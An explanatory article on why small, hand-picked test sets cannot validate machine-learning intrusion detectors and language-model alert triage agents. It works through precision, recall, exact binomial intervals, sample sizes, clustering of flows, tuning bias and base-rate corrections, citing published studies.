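# Why small hand-picked test scenarios cannot validate AI-based intrusion detection and incident triage

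## What intrusion detectors and triage systems do, and how they are scored

An intrusion detection system is software that watches a computer network or a single machine for signs of attack and raises an alert when it finds one. Most large organisations run such software around the clock and have a security operations centre (SOC), the team that reads the alerts and responds to attacks. Researchers have trained machine-learning models to recognise attacks for more than twenty years. More recently, developers have begun to use large language models for triage, which means deciding which alerts a person should see.

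*An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) lists many studies that report accuracy of 98% or more for learned detectors on public test data, but notes that real intrusions remain frequent and often go undetected for weeks or months. To understand how both can be true, we need to know what these systems take in, what they put out, and how testers score that output.

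### From a connection to a decision

Suppose an outsider is guessing the password of a company's server. Each guess opens a connection, which consists of packets, small parcels of data with a header (sender, recipient, protocol) and a payload (the content). Detection has moved towards flows because encryption now hides much of the payload and fast links carry more traffic than a detector can comfortably inspect in full, according to *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026).

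A flow is a summary record of one network conversation, without its content. A router groups packets that share the same two addresses, two port numbers and protocol, and exports one record for them, usually in a format called NetFlow or its standardised successor, IPFIX. The record gives the start time, the duration, the number of packets and bytes, and the flags that mark how the connection opened and closed. For one password guess, it might show two seconds, 24 packets and four kilobytes, but not which password the attacker tried or whether the login succeeded.

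The detector reads this record and returns a verdict. A learned detector usually computes a score first, say 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold its operators have set. The alert then goes to the SIEM (security information and event management system), where the SOC collects and searches its logs and alerts, including the server's own login records and alerts from other tools.

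The next step is triage, the first decision on whether to dismiss an alert or escalate it to a person for investigation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of alerts analysts face at tens of thousands a day, of which a negligible fraction turn out to be confirmed compromises. Many of the rest are what the paper calls benign triggers, where a rule has correctly matched a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that setting. The password alert could come from an attacker, or from a backup script whose password expired last night. Nobody can tell which from the flow record alone, so someone has to look at the login records and know about the script. An unnecessary escalation wastes an analyst's time, while a wrongly dismissed alert may never get a second look, allowing the attack behind it to continue.

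### Rules, classifiers, anomaly detectors and agents

The oldest detectors, which are still the most common, match traffic against signatures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *signature*, defines one as a recognisable pattern associated with an attack, such as a particular string of bytes in a virus. Snort and Suricata, two widely used open-source programs, compare traffic with large sets of such patterns. Rules can also count events. For example, one rule in the set that Tsegai and colleagues ran fires when the same source causes repeated "bad request" errors on a web server. When a signature matches, the analyst can see why the alert fired. But a signature can only catch an attack that somebody has already seen and written a pattern for. According to MITRE's *Network Traffic Signature Analysis*, an entry in a public catalogue of defensive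 techniques, attackers usually evade signatures by altering a known attack, disguising or encrypting its content, or using a flaw that nobody has yet described.

A supervised classifier learns to tell attacks from normal traffic using examples that people have labelled. A random forest, a standard method, builds many decision trees, each a chain of questions about a flow (did it last less than a second, did it carry more than so many bytes), and combines their votes. Feng and Sakurai (2025) explain in *Network Intrusion Detection* that experts have to go through logs, payloads and system behaviour to produce the labels, and that even experts can struggle to tell an attack from something merely odd. A classifier can recognise a variant of an attack it has learned, but its training provides no direct information about an attack family (a group of attacks that work in a similar way, such as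 port scans or password guessing) missing from its examples.

Anomaly detectors build a model of normal traffic, without using labelled attacks, and flag whatever departs from it. One common design, the autoencoder, is a neural network trained only on normal flow records to compress and then reconstruct them. It reconstructs unusual records badly, and the size of the error serves as the score. In principle, anomaly detectors can catch attacks nobody has seen before, but Campos notes that they also flag rare but harmless behaviour, and that if an attacker was already inside the network during training, the model may have learned to treat the attack as normal.

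Language models are mostly used later in the chain. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) reports that they have found limited use on raw traffic because low-level, protocol-specific records are far from the natural language they learned from. Triage suits them better. An agent (a language model that can use tools) starts from one alert, queries the SIEM for other activity on the same machine around the same time, reads the results, and may query again before it dismisses or escalates the alert. It can also write out its reasons, so an analyst can check them and overrule its verdict. That verdict depends on the searches the agent chose as well as on the alert, so a test that supplies all the relevant evidence in advance doesn't measure whether the agent can find it.

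Learned detectors are far more common in journals than in security operations centers (SOCs). Dietz, Mühlhauser and colleagues (2024), in *The Missing Link in Network Intrusion Detection*, describe the systems in use as largely signature-based. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, from May 2026, also reports a heavy dependence on rules for detectors that read the logs of individual machines. Both are judgements about the field rather than counts of installations. Many products now combine rules with a learned component.

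### Why Sommer and Paxson expected trouble

*Outside the Closed World* (2010), by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, is a classic explanation of the gap between published research and practice. They asked why machine learning had succeeded at recommending products, reading printed text and filtering spam, yet was hardly used in working intrusion detection. Paxson knew the operational side, having written Bro, the network monitor now called Zeek.

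They mainly argued that machine learning is better at finding things similar to what it has already seen than at finding new things. A spam filter learns from plentiful examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has examples only of normal traffic and has to treat everything else as suspect. That would work in a closed world, where the examples cover everything normal that can happen, but networks don't meet that condition. Even on a single network, the volume of traffic, the length of connections and the mix of applications vary widely within hours, and most unusual activity is harmless.

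Other difficulties make this one worse. A poor book recommendation does little harm, whereas a missed intrusion can do great damage and each false alarm uses up an analyst's time. Good training data are scarce because organisations do not like to share their traffic. Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between a detector's output and its meaning for the operator. For example, a machine that sends ten times its usual volume at night may be leaking data or running a backup, and the label "anomalous" fits both. They listed sound evaluation among the hard problems, and advised researchers to choose a narrow, well-understood kind of attack and to learn why a detector works before trusting its score.

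That was sixteen years ago, before deep learning was widely used in the field. Recent surveys still treat the problem as unsolved. El Mahdaouy and colleagues restate the semantic gap and write that its effects persist in deep-learning detectors. Feng and Sakurai call the practical use of neural-network detectors "very limited", and blame scarce labels, unstable performance outside the laboratory, and decisions that analysts cannot interpret. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) states the closed-world argument in its now broader form, that models trained on benchmark data rarely generalise to the diversity of real traffic. Language-model agents address part of the semantic gap, since they can look up local context and explain their decisions, but they do not make evaluation easier.

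### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Every score in this field starts from four counts. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 flows through a detector and knows that 100 of them belong to attacks.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack flows | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives | 100 |
| Normal flows | 99 false positives | 9,801 true negatives | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

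Recall is the share of real attacks that the system flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Some authors call it the detection rate or true-positive rate, and others report its complement, the false-negative rate, which is 20% here. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system wrongly flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real attacks, here 80 out of 179, or about 45%, so more than half of the alerts an analyst opens are false alarms. Precision falls as attacks become rarer, and on a working network they are usually much rarer than one flow in a hundred.

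Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: 80 plus 9,801 out of 10,000, or 98.8%. It sounds like the summary a buyer wants and is the least useful of these numbers. A program that never raised an alert would get all 9,900 normal flows right and score 99.0%, beating the detector while catching nothing. Campos recommends precision, recall and measures built from them for this reason. The commonest such measure is F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

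F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

The F1 score for the table is 160/279, or 0.57. F1 leaves out true negatives, so the large volume of easy normal traffic cannot inflate it. But it gives a missed attack the same weight as a false alarm, which few SOCs would accept.

All these numbers were measured at one threshold. If the operators lower it, the same model might catch 95 of the attack flows and raise 495 false alarms. Recall would rise to 95%, precision would drop to 16%, and F1 would fall by half to 0.28. Researchers often summarise a detector over every possible threshold by plotting one rate against another and measuring the area under the curve. This helps in comparing two models, and Campos prefers the precision-recall version of the curve where attacks are scarce. But a SOC runs one threshold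 at a time and has to handle the false alarms it produces.

Pooled figures can also hide a detector's failure on particular types of attack. Suppose 75 of the 100 attack flows came from a single port scan, in which an attacker tries one network port after another, and the detector caught them all. The other 25 came from a data theft, and it caught five. Recall is still 80%, but it is only 20% for the theft, which matters more. In real tests, Campos found that models that looked acceptable when they only had to separate attacks from normal traffic often failed on the less common attack types. El Mahdaouy and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for each type of attack, along with "precision at K", the share of real attacks among the K cases that the system ranks as most suspicious. If K is the number of alerts that analysts can read in a day, this approximates the share of the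 alerts they read that are real attacks.

The same calculations apply to triage, with alerts in place of flows and escalations in place of positive verdicts. A system that escalated every alert would have perfect recall but save no work, so testers also need to report the share of alerts it escalates.

A detector's score depends on what the tester counts as well as on the formula. An attack run, meaning one staged or real attack from start to end, may produce thousands of flows. If a detector flags 50 of the 5,000 flows from one password-guessing run, its recall is 1% by flows and 100% by runs. Either figure can be the right one to report, depending on whether a single alert is enough to make an analyst investigate.

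### What it means to validate a system

Validating a detector or triage system here means producing evidence that a named system, at a fixed threshold, will reach a stated recall and false-alarm load on a stated network, against the attacks it will meet. For example, the claim might be that version 4.2, at threshold 0.9, will flag at least 70% of password-guessing and data-theft runs on the head-office network, with no more than 40 false alarms a day.

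Under this definition, a new model version, a new set of rules or a reworded prompt makes a new system, and the old result does not automatically carry over. False alarms are counted per day because analysts have an alert budget, the number of false alarms they have time to read each day. Even a 1% false alarm rate yields 10,000 alerts a day on a million normal flows. The definition includes the words "will meet" because validation is a forecast, and most of the attacks in question have not happened yet. There is little current official guidance on all this. NIST's own handbook, the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* by Scarfone and Mell (2007), is nearly twenty years old, and by July 2022 the agency had retired a draft revision because the comments on it no longer fitted the technology or the threats.

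The tests people offer as validation often cover much less than the claims they are meant to support. Someone writes half a dozen alerts, decides the correct answer to each, and asks a language model to sort them. An engineer replays a few known attacks on a quiet network and checks that an alert appears. A vendor gives a demonstration using attacks, background traffic and a threshold it chose itself. Academic tests can also be small. One of the two triage sets in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), a study of language models in security incident analysis, holds 35 alerts, five of them real attacks.

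A recorded scenario is more substantial, but even a large number of alerts can cover only a few kinds of attack. Tsegai and colleagues drew their 1,247 alerts from one four-day recording of a laboratory network under attack. They chose it from eight available scenarios because it had the fewest alerts, which made repeated runs practical, without considering how any system performed on it. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two kinds of web-server probing and two from an attempt to gain administrator rights, all within a single campaign.

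The four public flow datasets that Campos used hold between 2.5 million and 16 million records each, yet some of their attack types ran on only one day. Campos wanted to train on some attacks and test on others of the same type, but these types had no second attack to test on. Campos could merge some of these types with similar ones but had to leave the rest out of the comparison between attack types.

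## What a handful of test cases can and cannot show

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) tested a triage agent on six synthetic alerts. The alerts reported an exploit against Apache Struts (software for building web applications), password guessing, database commands hidden in a web request, a file that matched known malware, a program that identified itself to a web server by a suspicious name, and a port scan. Two systems, given added information about known threats and how important each machine was, decided whether to escalate or close each alert. One applied fixed rules, and the other was an agent running Mistral, a small language model, on a local computer.

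Neither system escalated a harmless alert. Recall was 0.75 for the rules and 1.00 for the agent, and the simulated time to triage an alert fell from 7.5 to 6.0 minutes. The authors introduced the agent as a minimal prototype to show feasibility, but they concluded that such triage can reduce missed detections and save time without losing precision.

In a test of six alerts, the rules could reach a recall of exactly 0.75 only by catching three of four attacks. The test therefore contained four attacks and two harmless alerts, and the agent caught only one more attack than the rules did.

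### The range around a perfect score

If the agent's true recall over all the attacks it might meet were only 60%, it would still catch four out of four with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 13%. That is too likely for this test to rule out a recall of 60%. If the true recall were 30%, the probability would be under 1%, and luck would be a poor explanation for the result.

The exact binomial interval, which statisticians also call the Clopper-Pearson interval, draws a line between these cases. For k correct verdicts in n cases, its lower end L and upper end U satisfy:

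- probability of k or more correct verdicts, if the true rate is L, = 2.5%
- probability of k or fewer correct verdicts, if the true rate is U, = 2.5%

If testers repeated the test many times on fresh random cases, at least 95% of the intervals they built this way would contain the true rate. When all n verdicts are right, the upper limit U is 100% and the lower limit L satisfies Lⁿ = 0.025. For four attacks, L is the fourth root of 0.025, or about 0.40.

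| | Result | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's recall | 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% |
| Rules' recall | 3 of 4 | 19% to 99% |
| False-positive rate, either system | 0 of 2 | 0% to 84% |

A system that missed half of all attacks and escalated three quarters of harmless alerts would fall inside both of the agent's intervals.

The textbook error bar, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails here. At a perfect score p is 1, so the error bar has zero width even though only four attacks were tested. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true scores. Even with 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They consider the exact interval wider than necessary and recommend two others. For the agent's recall, the Wilson interval runs from 51% to 100%, and a Bayesian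 interval that treats every rate as equally likely beforehand runs from 48% to 99%. These lower ends are about ten points above the exact interval's 40%. Catching 29 attacks out of 29 would raise the exact interval's lower end to 88%.

Comparing two systems is harder than scoring one. The rules and the agent judged the same alerts, so only the alerts they disagreed on can show which is better, and there was only one. If the two were equally good, a single disagreement would favour the agent half the time. By the usual 5% standard, a tester needs at least six disagreements that all favour the same system, since equally good systems would produce that result about 3% of the time. This test had only four attacks, so no outcome could have established a difference in recall.

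Bowyer and colleagues' method for two separately tested systems gives about a 78% chance that the agent's recall is higher, which is a reason to run a larger test. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, calculates how many cases a comparison needs from the size of the gap. By the standard formula it uses, an 80% chance of noticing a rise in recall from 75% to 90% requires about 100 attacks for each system.

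### How many cases a claim needs

If a system makes no errors in n cases, the highest error rate u still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05. Because ln 0.05 ≈ −3, u is roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For example, if a system raises no false alarms on 300 harmless alerts, its false-positive rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence.

Medical researchers use the rule of three when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling such trials, restricts the rule to samples above 30 and warns that seeing no side effects doesn't mean the drug has none. For the two harmless alerts in the six-alert test, the rule gives an impossible upper limit of 150%. The exact formula gives 78%, compared with 84% in the table, because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper limit instead of splitting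 it between the upper and lower limits.

The same reasoning gives the number of attacks a system must catch, without a miss, to support a claim about recall. For a claimed recall R, that number is the logarithm of 0.05 divided by the logarithm of R, rounded up. Allowing one miss raises the number:

| Recall to support, at 95% confidence | Attacks needed with no miss | Attacks needed with one miss |
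|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9 | 14 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Aerospace engineers have long used the 90% row. *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution*, from the standards organisation ASTM, describes how companies qualify inspectors who look for cracks in hardware. An inspector gets 29 independent chances to find a crack of a given size and passes by finding them all. An inspector who misses one may get 17 more chances and passes by finding all of those, for a total of 45 out of 46. With this second chance, an inspector whose true detection rate is exactly 90% passes about 7% of the time, more than the 5% that 95% confidence allows. A tester who wants 95% confidence should therefore fix the number of cases and the number of misses allowed before starting.

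Twenty-nine attacks is also only the minimum, and many good systems would fail a test that allows no misses. A detector with a true recall of 95% catches all 29 only 23% of the time, so a test needs more attacks to leave room for a few misses. ASTM also says that all 29 cracks must be of the same type and size, because the chance of finding a crack differs between types. By the same logic, a test with 25 port scans and four data thefts cannot support a claim about how well a system detects data theft.

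False-positive rates usually have to be far lower than miss rates, so testing them takes more cases. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how many trials are needed when people try to draw harmful output from AI models, and the same arithmetic applies here. To support an error rate below 1%, a tester needs 299 trials without an error, and to support one below 0.1%, about 3,000. If one model errs 1% of the time, showing that another errs half as often takes about 3,700 trials of each.

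### Why half a million flows can be 14 attacks

These formulas count independent cases, where the verdict on one case doesn't help predict the verdict on another. Flows from the same attack run aren't independent. For example, a password-guessing tool opens thousands of nearly identical connections, and a detector that flags one will probably flag most of the others.

CIC-IDS2017 is one of the four datasets that Campos used. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded it over five days in July 2017 on a testbed, a laboratory network in which both normal traffic and attacks are generated on purpose. The attack rows in Campos's table of classes add up to 556,556 flows, but these come from only 14 attack runs. The larger CIC-IDS2018 has about 2.7 million attack flows, nearly five times as many, from 17 runs.

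The flows are also unevenly spread over the runs. *A Review of Various Datasets for Machine Learning Algorithm-Based Intrusion Detection System* (2025) lists 231,073 flows from Hulk (a tool that floods a web server with requests), 158,930 from port scanning and 128,027 from a distributed flood, which together make up about 93% of the attack flows. Infiltration, in which an attacker gets a foothold inside the network, supplied 36, and an exploit of the Heartbleed flaw in encryption software supplied 11. According to the schedule in the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *IDS 2017*, the Hulk attack lasted 17 minutes, came from one machine and targeted one web server. A detector that recognises this one attack gets credit for more than 40% of the attack flows.

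Sources differ slightly on the number of runs. *An incremental hybrid adaptive network-based IDS in Software Defined Networks* (2024) lists about 18 time windows, because the port scan and the infiltration each took place in several. Public datasets rarely identify runs, so Campos had to approximate some by the day they happened. Either count gives tens of thousands of flows per run.

Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect. If each run contributes m flows, and r is the correlation between verdicts on flows from the same run (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if the detector always flags all or none of them), then:

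design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If 1,000 attack flows come from 10 runs of 100 flows each, and the correlation within a run is r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. The 1,000 flows then carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. With r = 1, they carry exactly as much as 10. Recording more flows from the same runs barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed the number of runs divided by r, which is 20 when r = 0.5.

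Uneven run sizes reduce the number of independent cases further. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, a review of how to plan medical trials that treat whole clinics or villages as units, corrects for this by multiplying m by 1 + c², where c is the standard deviation of the run sizes divided by their mean. For CIC-IDS2017, 1 + c² is about 4.3. If r is 0.5, its half a million attack flows are equivalent to six or seven independent cases, and if r is only 0.1, about 33. Both values of r are assumptions, but recall pooled over all the flows is far less certain than the size of the file suggests.

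Kaur cautions that putting an effective number of cases into the binomial formula gives only a rough guide. Better methods work with the groups directly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) adjusts the standard error for questions that belong together, and *evalci* resamples whole groups instead of single answers. Neither is reliable with very few groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that represented the groups explicitly gave intervals of the right width across all sample sizes.

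A simpler solution is to score each run once, as detected or missed, and apply the binomial interval to the runs, but this treats a port scan and a botnet as the same kind of case, which violates ASTM's condition. With this method, a detector that caught all 14 runs in CIC-IDS2017 would have a lower limit of 81% on recall. Campos's table has only one run each for the botnet, the distributed flood and the three web attacks, and catching one attack out of one supports a recall of at least 5% for that type.

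Triage tests have the same problem, since hundreds of alerts can come from a single campaign, as they did in the test by Tsegai and colleagues. Running a language model ten times on the same six alerts gives 60 verdicts, which show how consistent the model is on those alerts but not how it would handle a seventh. Similarly, AFGROW, an engineering reference on crack growth, notes that repeated inspections of one crack reveal nothing about how detection varies between cracks.

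### Why hand-picked cases are worse than few cases

All the intervals above describe chance variation from random sampling, so they apply only if the test cases were drawn at random from the attacks and alerts that the system will encounter. When the builder of a test chooses the cases, the interval is just as easy to calculate but no longer describes anything useful.

Suppose that 30% of the attacks on a network are obvious and 70% are subtle, and that a detector catches every obvious attack and one in five subtle ones. Its true recall is 44%. If a builder who thinks mostly of obvious attacks writes 29 of them, the detector catches them all, and the formula gives a lower limit of 90%. Another 270 obvious attacks would raise that limit to 99%, more than twice the true recall. A tester who drew ten attacks at random would probably see four or five caught. The exact interval for four out of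 ten is wide, 12% to 74%, but it contains the true recall.

Kaur makes the general point that a clean result on cases from one source places no upper limit on the error rate for cases from another, unless the tester can justify an assumption that links the two. In the example, that link would be the share of subtle attacks, which the builder never measured.

People who write test cases tend to write clear ones, because they need to be sure of the right answer. Lazer and colleagues describe three of the agent's six decisions. It escalated a severe exploit attempt on a critical web server and a known malicious file on a critical machine in the personnel department, and it closed an alert about an automated build system that showed no sign of malice. An analyst would hardly hesitate over any of them. Alerts are difficult when the evidence points both ways, as with a login at an odd hour from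 an administrator who is travelling. The same applies to tests of crack inspections. According to AFGROW, adding many very large cracks to a demonstration does not make the estimate more precise, because nobody doubted that inspectors would find them.

The builder's knowledge can also leak into the system. In another demonstration from the same survey, an agent labelled short windows of synthetic network traffic as normal or anomalous and was compared with two statistical detectors. Only the agent received notes describing harmless patterns, such as regular backups, and malicious ones, such as sudden surges in volume. It reached an F1 score of 0.81 against 0.74, and the survey points to the statistical detectors' false alarms on regular traffic. In both verdicts the survey quotes, the agent reasoned from the patterns in its notes. Such notes might help on a real network too, but this test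 can't show how much, because the traffic contained the situations the notes described.

Tuning causes the same problem less visibly. An engineer runs the test cases, sees a mistake, rewrites the prompt and tries again until every case passes. If ten versions of a prompt each have a true recall of 60% and make independent mistakes, the chance that at least one of them catches four attacks out of four is about 75%. Real versions tend to fail on the same cases, so the true figure would be lower, but the best of ten scores still tends to overstate recall. Only held-out cases, which are used for testing and never for training or tuning, avoid this bias.

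Researchers who use public data make similar choices when they pick a dataset or decide which attack types to keep. In *Recurrent Biases and Fallacies in Dataset-Driven Intrusion Detection Research*, Muhammad (2026) checked intrusion-detection studies from 2020 to 2024 against a list of 20 reasoning errors. Sampling bias, cherry-picking and hasty generalisation were among the five that kept recurring.

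### What small tests are good for

Small tests are much better at refuting claims than at supporting them. If a vendor states that a product catches every password-guessing attack, one missed attack disproves it. A claim about a rate takes a few more misses to refute. A system with a true recall of 90% would miss three or more attacks out of six only 1.6% of the time, so three misses in six random attacks are strong evidence against the claim, provided the attacks come from the population the claim covers. Three misses among the six hardest attacks a tester could devise show that the system has weaknesses, but they reveal little about its recall on ordinary attacks.

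Kaur shows that whether one failure outweighs many successes depends on how common failures are. Suppose one model produces harmful output on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%. Over 520 prompts, the worse model should fail about five times, so a clean run is about 14 times as likely to come from the better model, and a run with exactly one failure is still about 7 times as likely to. If both rates were ten times lower, a clean run would be only 1.3 times as likely to come from the better model, and a run with one failure would be 1.5 times as likely to come from the worse one. A failure is therefore more informative than a clean run only when failures are too rare for the test to show many.

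A few well-chosen cases can also provide more evidence than thousands of routine ones. Kaur imagines a test that exposes a bad system 90% of the time and wrongly condemns a good one 10% of the time. If a system passes once, the odds that it is good rise ninefold. If a bad system fails one routine prompt in a thousand and a good one fails one in two thousand, a system would have to pass about 4,400 routine prompts in a row to provide the same evidence. This is the best argument for small tests by experts, and Bowyer and colleagues note that carefully labelled specialised sets often represent real tasks better than large, easy ones.

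But the argument holds only if the tester knows how often the procedure rejects bad systems and how often it rejects good ones. Measuring the first rate requires running the procedure on a system already known to be bad, and Kaur's figures are only illustrative. If the procedure also rejected 85% of good systems, one pass would raise the odds that a system is good by a factor of only 1.5. In the six-alert test, the fixed rules can serve as the weaker system. They caught three of the four attacks, so only one attack alert could distinguish them from the agent.

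Engineers need small tests most during development. A dozen alerts with known answers will show within minutes whether a new prompt has broken the connection to the SIEM or made the agent close every alert. Lazer and colleagues also used their six alerts this way, to check that all 12 of the agent's actions complied with its policy and appeared in the log. One successful run is enough to show that a system can do a task. Many teams also keep past mistakes as a regression set, cases that every new version must get right. This protects against old errors coming back, but the developers have tuned the system on every case in the set, so the pass rate doesn't estimate recall.

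For some attacks, only a small test is possible. An organisation may face a particular kind of sabotage once in ten years, and nobody can collect 29 independent examples of it. Crack detection has the same problem, and NASA has published guidance for demonstrations with fewer than 29 flawed specimens. A tester can still replay the two or three known cases and report what data the system received at each step, when it raised an alert and what it missed. A recall percentage would add nothing to this report. For failures too rare to test in sufficient numbers, Kaur recommends stating openly that clean results cannot certify the system and naming the other evidence behind the decision.

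## Correcting the score for how rare attacks are

A large, random test can accurately measure a detector's recall and false-positive rate but still give the wrong precision for the network where the detector will run. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of cases on that network that are real attacks. Attacks are common in test files because people staged them, but they are usually thousands of times rarer on a working network.

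### From recall and false alarms to precision

Write R for recall, F for the false-positive rate and b for the base rate. Out of all cases, a share b × R are attacks that the system flags, and a share (1 − b) × F are harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = (b × R) / (b × R + (1 − b) × F)

The correction uses Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of an alert given an attack into the chance of an attack given an alert. Suppose a network carries a million flows a day, 20 of them malicious, and a detector has 99% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. It flags about 20 malicious flows and 1,000 harmless ones. Precision is about 2%, so an analyst opens 50 false alarms for every real one.

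Raising recall to 100% would barely change this, since the detector misses only about one malicious flow every five days on average. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would leave 100 false alarms a day and raise precision to 17%. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.002%.

The rule is simpler in odds:

odds that an alert is real = odds of an attack beforehand × (R / F)

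Before the alert, the odds of an attack here are 1 to 50,000. R / F is 990, so the odds after the alert are about 1 to 50. R / F is the factor by which an analyst should raise the odds of an attack when an alert arrives, and it is the same on every network where the two rates hold.

### Axelsson's small network

Axelsson (1999) brought this calculation to intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a test for it. In Axelsson's medical example, a test is right 99% of the time and one person in 10,000 has the disease, so a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

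For the security case, Axelsson imagined an installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users that together produce a million log records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day, leaving ten records each, give 20 intrusive records in a million, the same base rate as in the example above. With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, 66% of alarms are real. If recall drops to 70%, 58% are still real. But if the false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% are real even with perfect recall. Axelsson counted ten records as one event, so a rate of one in 1,000 means 100 false alarms a day among 100,000 events, against two real ones. The false-positive rate therefore limits a detector's usefulness far more than recall does.

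Nobody had run experiments in computer security on how many false alarms people will tolerate, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. He judged that most of them would have lost faith in a device well before half of its alarms were false. Later experiments suggest that false alarms also affect judgement. According to *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), Dutt and colleagues trained some people on simulated alarms of which 52% were real threats and others on alarms of which 12% were. When both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real, the first group caught more threats and made fewer false accusations. Even 12% is far above the 2% in Axelsson's example.

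The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compares the requirement of one false alarm in 100,000 events with published test results. Several detectors had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than this. A few came close, including the best signature-based system in an evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Axelsson suspected that this evaluation made false alarms too easy to avoid, because the attacks changed between the training and test data but the background traffic did not.

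The argument is weakest in its inputs. Axelsson called the probabilities subjective and asked for measurements, and noted that using ten records as the unit was a simplification. The formula holds for any inputs, but the 2% is only as reliable as the guess of two intrusions a day.

### The same correction for triage

For its triage test, *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* ran Snort and Suricata over recorded laboratory traffic and counted an alert as real if it matched a malicious flow. The larger of the two resulting sets has 100 alerts, half of them real. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, escalated all 50 real alerts and 4 of the 50 harmless ones, so its precision was 93% (50 of 54).

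In a SOC where one alert in 1,000 is a real attack, a model with the same rates, 100% recall and 8% false positives, escalates about 80 harmless alerts for each attack, so its precision is about 1%. The model is still useful because it removes 92% of the harmless alerts, but an analyst who expected nine in ten escalations to be real would find that about one in 80 is.

OpenAI's GPT-5 did better on harmless alerts, clearing all 50, and caught 48 of the attacks, so its precision on the test was 100%. By the exact interval from the previous section, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 7%. At one attack per 1,000 alerts, its precision could therefore be anywhere from about 1% to 100%. The same range would apply to any newer model that also clears all 50.

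The second set has five attacks and 30 harmless alerts. GPT-5 caught four of the five attacks and cleared all 30 harmless alerts. The 95% interval is 28% to 99% for its recall and 0% to 12% for its false-positive rate. All four models in the comparison caught four of the five attacks. They included the small GPT-4o-mini, which escalated 16 of the 30 harmless alerts. Five attacks were too few to separate the strongest model from the weakest on recall.

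### Base rates that people have measured

The assumption of one attack per 1,000 alerts turns out to be generous. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, worked with the SOC of the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research computing centre in Illinois. They traced the causes of 14.4 million network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022:

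| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempts that failed | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

In the first row, one alert in 13,000 came from an attack. There were only three attacks, and 1,101 of the 1,114 attack alerts came from a single incident, in which an intruder got into a database server that had an account without a password. Without that incident, the base rate would be about one in a million. A SOC that measures its own base rate should therefore count attacks as well as alerts, and expect the rate to vary widely from year to year.

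The definition of an attack matters even more. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates on the 100-alert set would give a precision of 82% if failed attempts counted as attacks, and 0.1% if only successful ones did. Benchmarks usually count port scans and password guessing as attacks even when they fail, but the Illinois centre blocks most of them automatically, so its analysts don't need to read those alerts.

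These figures come from one SOC on an unusually open network. They cover only network alerts, a quarter of which the researchers could not explain, and they leave out attacks that raised no alert. The SOC recorded 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, and its network alerts did not reveal four of them, so a triage system with perfect recall on alerts would still have missed those four.

Interviews and surveys give higher base rates. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives*. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. The researchers attribute most of that 99% to benign triggers, and caution against reading the figure as a measure of how well the tools perform. One survey participant reported one real threat in every 100 alerts, and another reported 50 legitimate alerts in every 200.

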